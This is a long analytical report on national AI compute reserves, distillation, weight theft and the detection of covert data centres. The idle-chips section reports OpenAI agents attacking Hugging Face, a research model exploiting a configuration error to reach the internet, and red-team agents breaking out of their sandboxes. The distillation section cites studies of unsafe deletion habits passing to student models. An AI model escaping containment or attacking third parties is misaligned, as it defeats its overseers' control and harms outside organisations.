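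No public estimate of the cost of conversion appears to exist, but a rough upper limit can be calculated. Networking made up about 16% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025. The same share of the reference cluster's $6.4 billion of IT hardware would be about $1 billion, and an owner who kept the links inside each rack would pay less. Ninety days without customers would add $630 million in lost rental income at $2 per chip-hour. Conversion could therefore cost up to $1.6 billion, more than twice the $700 million it takes to rent chips for the run.

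An owner can avoid most of this by paying for a training network at the start. Beam's developers used the same type of rack and the same links between racks for training and core inference. They also changed the number of chips on the training side during the run without losing progress, so an owner might be able to free chips in batches.

Reinforcement learning makes conversion easier still, because most of it is inference. In Beam's case, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips did inference for every chip that updated the weights. A state with a large inference fleet and a modest training cluster could use both for post-training, but it would still have to pretrain its own model on the training cluster or start from someone else's.

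### National programmes as reserves

Most government AI programmes would function as reserves, though few governments describe them that way. The table shows how long each country's public chips would take to complete the reference run if used for nothing else.

| | Public chips | Time for the reference run | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | 7 years | Start-ups, sensitive uses |
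| South Korea | 10,000 newer chips, planned for 2027 | 3 to 12 months | Level of the best Chinese open-weight models |
| Japan | 6,128 in ABCI 3.0 | 6.5 years | Industry and robotics |
| India | About 38,000 of mixed types, in many places | Over a year, if linked | Indian languages, public services |
| EU | Up to seven sites, planned for 2028 | About 3 months per site | Shared facilities for large models |

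#### The United Kingdom

Britain's Sovereign AI fund has £500 million to invest in start-ups. Its *Backing British AI Startups* offers each company up to 1 million GPU-hours on public supercomputers. On H100-class chips, that is about 1/350 of the reference run. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* reports more than 200 applications in three months, requesting a total of 67 million hours. That total may overstate demand, because the writer works for a company that sells computing and applicants tend to ask for more than they need. Even so, it would cover only a fifth of the reference run.

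The government has also given computing time to Cosine, a London company that is developing what it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model, Lumen Sovereign. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) says that Cosine will train the model from scratch on Isambard-AI and have it ready by the end of 2026. It was still in development in late October, according to techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*. With the whole of Isambard-AI for six months, Cosine could do about 7% of the reference run, so Lumen Sovereign will not be a frontier model by the standards of OpenAI or Anthropic. It may still suit a bank or a defence contractor that wants to check money-laundering alerts without sending data abroad.

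The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets out a £1.1 billion plan that includes £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030. That is an eighth of the cost of the reference cluster, but if chips keep improving at 49% a year, it might buy half of such a cluster by 2030. The government has set aside £150 million of the money for new types of inference chip, which helps British chip designers but adds least to a training reserve.

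Electricity is a weak point. OpenAI paused its plans for a data centre in north-east England in April 2026, citing energy costs as one reason, according to Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo Sign Deal*. It would have been useful for Britain to have a site in reserve that needed only chips.

Britain could not reach the frontier with these resources, and there is little sign that the government is trying to, apart from the label on Cosine's model. The first two contracts from a £180 million procurement scheme went to companies that will help the armed forces run AI and make government computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

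#### South Korea

South Korea had something like a reserve and is now trying to turn it into a frontier programme. In June 2025 it launched a competition to build national models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's best. Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Each has about 1,000 chips from the government. If these are all Nvidia B200s, running them for six months would provide about 3% of the compute used in the reference run.

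Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that the gap with the frontier had widened since April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, and experts from Korean companies reportedly agreed that the country needed far more investment. The government kept the competition, which will now concentrate on industrial uses, and proposed a separate frontier programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the new programme is to have 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. The budget passed on 2 December provides 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people, according to *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (The Korea Times, 2026).

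At Nvidia's published speeds, 10,000 Rubin chips could finish the reference run in about a year in 16-bit arithmetic, or in 83 days in 8-bit arithmetic if utilisation did not fall. South Korea could then match the largest known run of 2025 by 2028, when frontier runs may be more than twenty times bigger. The chips look sufficient for the more modest goal, since DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash with less than a hundredth of the reference run's compute. The Korean teams most need DeepSeek's skill at training capable models with little compute.

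The government has assigned 3.85 trillion won to the chips, or about $290,000 each. That is more than ten times the price of an H100, so it presumably also covers servers, networking, a building and some years of operation. Private investors are supposed to add 11 trillion won, which an opposition lawmaker called a burden on companies (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The form of the company that would receive the money was still undecided in late October.

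Critics also worry about paying twice. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University points out in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (The Korea Times, 2026) that users may prefer a successful frontier model to the older project's winners. But the older project has still served its purpose as a reserve if its teams supply the people for the new one.

South Korea also plans an inference fleet for a free public AI service. The 250 billion won budget is enough to rent about 2,000 B200s and serve 10 million users a day, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Those chips equal about 3% of the reference cluster, too few to be much of a training reserve, even though the service could reach a fifth of the population.

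#### Japan and India

Japan's main public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, opened in January 2025 with 6,128 H200s. That December, Japanese media reported that the government planned to put about ¥1 trillion over five years into a new company, with SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks among its backers, to build a model with a trillion weights. That is about $6.5 billion, enough to buy most of the reference cluster if all of it went on hardware. Spread over five years, it would buy only part of the cluster needed to train a frontier model, and the size needed grows every year. Japan could probably train a good industrial model, which seems to be the intention.

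India's government subsidises chips that private data-centre companies own. By late 2025 its IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000 accelerators of several kinds. It promised the start-up Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months to build a national model, enough compute for about 5% of the reference run. India has plenty of engineers but no cluster large enough for them to learn to run a very large training job. The mission's stated priorities are Indian languages and access for start-ups.

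#### The European Union

The EU has the largest plan. In July 2026 it invited companies to bid to build up to seven "gigafactories", where the EU and 18 member states would buy computing time. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* puts the expected investment at more than €30 billion, two-thirds of it private. The deadline for some of the bids has moved to 30 December, and the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. The gigafactories should be operating within 18 months, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), or by around the middle of 2028 if there are no delays.

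€30 billion would buy about four reference clusters at today's prices and perhaps eight in 2028, roughly one for each of the seven sites. Together, the sites would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third of what a single frontier training run may need by then. Germany's research ministry has spoken of more than 100,000 AI processors at each site. If those were the newest chips, both the total capacity and the cost would be several times higher.

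Much of the money is uncertain too. Member states have pledged about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports, citing another outlet, that only €1 billion of the €5 billion expected from the EU is available before the next long-term budget. Its sources among the bidders say few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models.

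Those bidders particularly object to a requirement to divide capacity equally between training and inference, since they estimate actual demand at about 30% for training and 70% for inference. The requirement makes little commercial sense, but it makes more sense as a way to keep training capacity in reserve, because Europe would be paying to have the extra 20% of capacity ready. The Dutch government has declined to pay in advance, and wrote in March that it did not want to commit to a large reservation at gigafactories that might never be built.

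The plan gives Europe chips but no developer to train a frontier model on them. A site that sells computing time to universities, ministries and small companies has no team of its own to plan a frontier training run, and someone would have to persuade the other users to stop using the site for several months.

### Companies with idle chips

Companies hold spare capacity for commercial reasons. A TechRadar article cites an analysis of some 23,000 cloud clusters whose GPUs were busy only 5% of the time, because customers had bought enough for their busiest day or feared a shortage. Most of that idle capacity is split into pieces too small for frontier training.

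OpenAI's pauses in 2026 come closer to showing what happens when a leading developer leaves training capacity unused. In August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It stopped again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

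On 1 October, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, ending an 11-day pause that began in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escape routes, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also tightened its networks, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and cut off internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year and have not verified the repairs.

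This work took only 11 days because none of it involved assembling chips or people, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast a government could start from a reserve. It does help estimate the cost of idle chips. If all of the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for R&D at the end of 2025 had been idle for 11 days, the loss would have been about $475 million at $2 an hour each. The real loss was probably smaller, since the pause covered only the most capable models and OpenAI could give some chips other work. At the same rate, a government that kept a cluster of that size idle for a year would lose almost $16 billion.

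### What a reserve insures against

Governments usually justify these programmes as protection against dependence on foreign technology. The cost of that protection depends on how close to the frontier they want to stay. A reserve of 30,000 H100-equivalents costs about $1.6 billion to build and is a fifth the size of the reference cluster. To remain a fifth of what the frontier requires, it would have to grow fivefold a year, and even with cheaper chips its cost would rise to about $5.5 billion after one year and more than $18 billion after two.

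A reserve that falls behind still has some use, but mostly for purposes other than frontier training. If American companies cut off a country's access, its hospitals and ministries would need a replacement within days, so a breakout time of 860 days would not help them. They would instead run an open-weight model on the chips the country already had. The same chips could later train specialised models for defence or other sensitive work, where a fixed level of capability may be enough.

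It therefore makes sense for a medium-sized country to spend first on assets that age slowly, such as sites with large grid connections, and on regular training runs that keep a team in practice. It can buy chips in smaller batches, connect them with a network that allows training, and use them for inference until it needs them for training. The risk is that nobody will sell it more chips in a crisis, when everyone else wants them too.

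Domestic chipmaking is meant to protect against that risk. Britain's government has invested in Fractile, a chip designer valued at more than £5 billion, partly to reduce reliance on what the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* calls "fragile overseas supply chains". But Britain has no factory that can make advanced accelerators, so it would still depend on TSMC or another foreign manufacturer. Japan is trying to build its own manufacturing capacity through Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022 that plans to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027. Even if Rapidus succeeds, Japan will still need ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory from another company.

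The bargaining argument has a similar weakness. A supplier has little reason to offer better terms if it knows its customer would need two years to replace it. The EU's gigafactories will also rely on American chips, under letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The Commission presents these letters as part of a trade agreement with the United States. The US government could not easily take the chips back, but it could refuse to allow replacements.

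South Korea has a much better bargaining position, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia needs to build its accelerators. Its 10,000 Rubin chips add little to that position. The two companies are leading a private investment of 800 trillion won (about $600 billion) in new chip production, according to World Journal's *韓砸35億元拚全球最高效主權AI模型 半導體榮景全民共享*. Cutting off the memory supply would badly hurt South Korea's own economy, so the threat is only credible in an extreme case. But a cutoff would take effect within months, while building a frontier model at home would take years.

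## Building on models that others have trained

A government or company with only a few thousand chips can get a capable model by building on one that someone else has trained. It can download open weights and train them further, train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, or steal the weights of a closed model.

### Further training from open weights

A developer that starts from open weights skips pretraining, which can save nearly all the computation. In January 2025, a team led by researchers at Stanford trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B further on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The new model, s1, solved up to 57% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics contest, compared with 27% for the version of Qwen it started from. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens,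 which by the 6 × N × D rule took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, or 2.5 million H100-hours. Seven chip-hours are too few to teach a model mathematics from nothing, so the further training mostly taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned.

A company that wants to compete in a particular field has to do more of the training itself. Cursor based its programming model Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token and was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which took about 6×10^24 FLOP. Cursor's own share would then be about 1.8×10^25 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the reference run. Cursor also avoided the experiments Moonshot had to run first. In the companies that Denain and Wu studied, total R&D compute was four to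 ten times that of the final runs, so Cursor probably saved more compute by avoiding the experiments than by not training the base model.

South Korea's government required teams in its national model competition to train their models from scratch, and a public dispute arose over how much they could borrow. In January 2026, the head of a start-up called Sionic AI claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by China's Z.ai, because one small group of weights looked very similar in both. Upstage showed outside experts its training records and intermediate versions of the model, and the accuser apologised. Naver Cloud, however, had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen with the weights almost unchanged, and the science ministry dropped the company from the competition that month for failing the independence requirement.

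The ministry allowed teams to use a published design but not trained weights. That rule leaves a large gap, because a team can start from random weights and still train on text that a foreign model generated.

Starting from open weights works only while someone keeps releasing strong models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that developers change their minds about releasing weights. Meta has moved away from open releases and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, while Baidu moved towards them after DeepSeek's success. The export licences that Beijing proposed in October 2026 could also stop Chinese developers from releasing their largest models.

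### What distillation passes on

In its original form, set out by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher gives to every possible next token. The student's error at each position is

error = −Σ p_teacher(token) × log p_student(token)

with the sum taken over the whole vocabulary. Companies that sell access to closed models do not reveal enough about these probabilities for this to work, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. A competitor can only train its student to predict the text the teacher wrote. The error is then −log p_student for the one token the teacher chose, and the student learns nothing about how close the alternatives were.

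Training a student model on worked solutions can help it far more than training it on answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on solutions from three commercial models. The small model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%. On MATH, a harder set, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on solutions, not much better than the 11% it reached with answers alone. The starting score on GSM8K is suspiciously low, since Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model scores about 78%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from ability the model already had but did not show in the expected form.

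Small student models also reproduce less of what the teacher can do. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion weights per token, with Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Model | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
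| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student does well on MATH for its size, but it keeps very little of its teacher's ability on GPQA, where guessing gets 25%. From this and a few other cases, which it calls patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One of its examples, Olmo 3, used a sixth as many training tokens as comparable open models, but distillation was only part of the method.

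A teacher model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much a student model will learn from it. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained student models with 0.6 billion weights to summarise and label articles. Students of a reasoning model scored almost 19 points higher than the untrained model on summary quality, while students of a non-reasoning model the same size as that teacher barely improved. But in a comparison of only 22 short articles, the reasoning model's students were less faithful to the source, scoring 55 against 74 for the other students.

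Students can also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach them. In one set of tests in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of a teacher that tended to delete things did so 35.5% of the time, up from 1.2% before. The rate varied from 9% to 60% between training runs. *Imprinting* (2026) looked for a similar effect by training students on correct answers to science questions from teachers that responded differently to harmful requests. None of the training examples contained a harmful request or a refusal, yet the researchers conclude that distillation can shift a student's behaviour.

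OpenAI has warned of the opposite problem, that safeguards often disappear when a competitor copies a model's abilities (Taipei Times, 2026). Both problems can occur because a developer that trains on another model's text has limited control over which traits its own model picks up. This is a particular concern for a ministry that wants a model it can trust, because checking the training text may not reveal the problem.

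### Accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of using outputs in this way on a large scale.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Continuing attempts to distil models from OpenAI and other American laboratories |
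| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million exchanges with Claude respectively |
| April 2026 | White House | Foreign entities, mainly in China | Coordinated campaigns, with no company named |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks |
| September 2026 | NSA, FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA | The four above, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |

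OpenAI made its accusation in a letter to a congressional committee, quoted by Defense One (2026). Anthropic published its first set of figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes the exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In the April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

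Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own servers, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot easily check how it linked accounts to those companies. The think tank SCSP shares Anthropic's concern, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* treats the figures as Anthropic's unverified allegations.

The September advisory lists which American models each company targeted. It says the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction. At least one of the advisory's technical claims is open to doubt. The agencies say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that the timing makes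 any effect on Kimi K3 unlikely. Anthropic had also disabled Fable worldwide in June, after the Commerce Department restricted it.

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US punished Chinese companies over it, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to a Reuters investigation published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

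The ministry is right that the technique is common. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used text from Kimi K2.5 at the start of post-training its Inkling model. But Thinking Machines was free to learn from Kimi K2.5, an open model, whereas the American complaint is about the use of false accounts to break a provider's terms. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April would allow sanctions for such conduct, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

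### How much distillation explains

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of its training, so the two companies obtained enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. On the same assumption, they would amount to 1.5 billion to 4 billion tokens. He may understate their value for small models, since DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into the Qwen students, but that is very little for a model the size of V4. Anthropic's count also covers only the use of Claude that it detected.

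A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that outputs from frontier models are excellent for getting a model started on reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to frontier models would set some laboratories back temporarily, and that small independent ones would suffer most because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

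The official's claim is harder to defend because distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's. An experiment in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also suggests this. A student that could consult a stronger model during training, and then learned from scores on its own attempts, averaged 59.8 when tested without help. A version that imitated the responses it got from consulting averaged 55.4. The student has to generate its attempts on its developer's chips, so copied text saves a smaller share of the total computing as reinforcement learning grows.

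### Stealing weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets the model itself, which distillation can only approximate, and needs few chips to run it. The thief can train away the model's safeguards and can also see the probability it assigns to every possible next token, so the stolen copy is more useful for distillation than the same model behind a paid service.

A stolen file of model weights holds only the result of training, not the training data, the software that prepared the data, the reinforcement-learning tasks or the record of failed experiments. A thief who wants to train the next model still needs these, along with a team and a computing cluster.

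A stolen model would add more to training capacity if it could do AI research. Claude's reported role in Anthropic's R&D suggests that a state that had such a model's weights could use it to do a lot of engineering work without depending on an American provider. But the state would need many more chips to run enough copies of the model, and researchers to direct them.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop.

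| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Developers seldom state their position on this scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its new security standard should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state programmes. That is close to level 3, with less protection against insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends levels 2 to 4, depending on a model's abilities, but this does not show which level the company has reached. RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.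 Anthropic cited that judgment when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. No leading developer appears to claim to have reached level 5.

No leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any, because a competent spy agency would try to leave no trace. The known leaks are less serious. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. The best-documented theft from a frontier developer involved know-how: in January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its clusters. Those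 files were more useful for building training capacity than a set of weights would have been.

### Following and leading

Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up with the leaders. The developer can find better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Only finding better methods can put it ahead, because the other two require a leader to have done the work already. But those two can save money, which the developer might spend on trying to overtake the leaders later.

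A follower may need far less compute than the leader. If efficiency triples each year, a developer that matches the leader seven months later needs about 53% as much compute. If distillation cut that by a further factor of four, which is within Epoch AI's estimate of "several-fold", the developer would need 13%. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the general efficiency gain comes from training on other models' outputs. A developer trying to reach a level that no model has reached benefits from neither reduction.

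People usually cite DeepSeek's published costs as evidence that a small budget is enough. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. Pretraining took up almost all of those hours and used about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the reference run. DeepSeek said the cost excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded staff and the price of buying the chips. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the full computing bill was between $25 million and $58 million.

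The September advisory also calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. Buying such data would hardly change the total. Four billion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used to distil R1, would have cost about $40,000 at the $10 per million that OpenAI then charged for GPT-4o's output. But DeepSeek would have avoided the cost of developing the teacher model, which OpenAI had paid.

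It is also unclear how much distilled data V3 was trained on. Many of the models that the agencies say DeepSeek targeted, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after both V3 and R1, so DeepSeek can only have used them for later versions. Some GPT-4 models were available in time. DeepSeek has said that V3's web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not include them deliberately.

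DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model. DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP in total, compared with a speculative 4×10^25 for o1. The tenfold difference fits what one would expect of a capable follower that knew from OpenAI's example that the approach worked.

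DeepSeek's later models show that V3's low cost was repeatable. At V3's cost per FLOP, pretraining V4.1-Flash in 2026 would have cost about $7 million. But if the leaked transcript is genuine, Liang Wenfeng wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators, which strongly suggests he thought DeepSeek would need larger runs than V3's to take the lead.

Followers sometimes overtake the models they learn from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. Anthropic, however, had full access to Opus and far more compute than a typical follower. DeepSeek has also invented training methods that others now use, but it published them, so its richer competitors could adopt them.

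Leaders also decide which models followers can learn from. Epoch AI points out that leaders could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. Followers would then have to learn from weaker models, while leaders used their best models to produce training data for their next ones.

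## Covert development and its detection

A covert programme may hide its site, its purpose or its results. A state may build a cluster in secret, the owner of a known cluster may lie about what it is for, or a developer may withhold its best model. An observer has to consider all three, and evidence about one is seldom much use for the others. A satellite image may reveal an unknown data centre, but it does not show whether the chips inside are training a model or running one for customers, or how good the model is.

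*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between accounting for the use of known data centres and checking for hidden ones. It treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as devices attached to the chips, interviews, whistleblowers and espionage. Most of those stronger methods require either the owner's cooperation or a source inside the programme, so a foreign observer usually has to start with what is visible from outside.

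### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking accelerator chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because every frontier programme needs the chips and few companies make them. Another reason is that a developer can link several modest sites into one large cluster, which an observer looking only for very big buildings could miss.

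*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ownership data to work out how many AI chips are unaccounted for. Of the world's 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Chinese owners hold another 1.12 million, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. These counts are probably in H100-equivalents, since the totals match Epoch AI's figures in that unit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million untraced.

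A million H100-equivalents would fill almost seven reference clusters. That is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because the untraced chips are presumably spread among many buyers. It could also be too low, because recorded owners may have passed chips on, as happened in the smuggling cases. Ownership records also do not show where chips are.

Tracking new chips would be easier than finding old ones. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, because nearly all of them pass through TSMC and three memory makers. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a secret factory capable of making frontier chips. If such tracking worked, a covert programme would have to rely on chips sold before it began, and those would soon fall behind the frontier. The tracking system is still only a proposal.

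### What a building gives away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers recognise an AI data centre from above. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and most factories lack. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because it also indicates how much computing the building can support:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

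The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one building of Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow stated in a permit gives a capacity of about 212 MW.

Other buildings are harder to assess from the outside. Epoch AI at first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

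The signs also fade as sites get smaller. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment outside | What has a similar power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chip factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
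| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chiller an office block might have.

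Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most facilities above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody has deliberately hidden them. That figure rests on thin evidence from one computer program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Its real limit could therefore lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how often the program mistakes other buildings for data centres, which would matter a great deal to someone searching a whole country.

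#### Power

An observer with access to a utility's records can look for a covert data center by searching for a large load that hardly changes between day and night. At 10 MW, this narrows the search but isn't conclusive, because cryptocurrency mines and many factories also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 such mines, some using as much as 500 MW.

A foreign observer rarely has such records but can see transmission lines. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much power as a large data centre and could have been converted into one.

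A site that generates its own power does not appear in a utility's records as a large customer, but its power plant may be visible from the air. In 2025 an aerial survey of xAI's Colossus found 35 gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

#### Construction

Satellite images are much better for following a known building project than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists points out that clearing land, laying foundations and putting up a roof change a large area over many months, whereas a finished data centre looks much the same from year to year. Old images are also cheaper and easier to get than new ones.

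In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, such images contradicted the builder Khazna, which announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100 MW data centre were complete. An image from 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also delayed the opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

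Converting an existing building involves less visible construction than putting up a new one, and it leaves observers less time to notice the work. xAI turned a disused factory into the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. The new substations and cooling equipment would still have been visible, but someone watching for cleared land would have missed the start of the project.

#### How much Epoch AI has located

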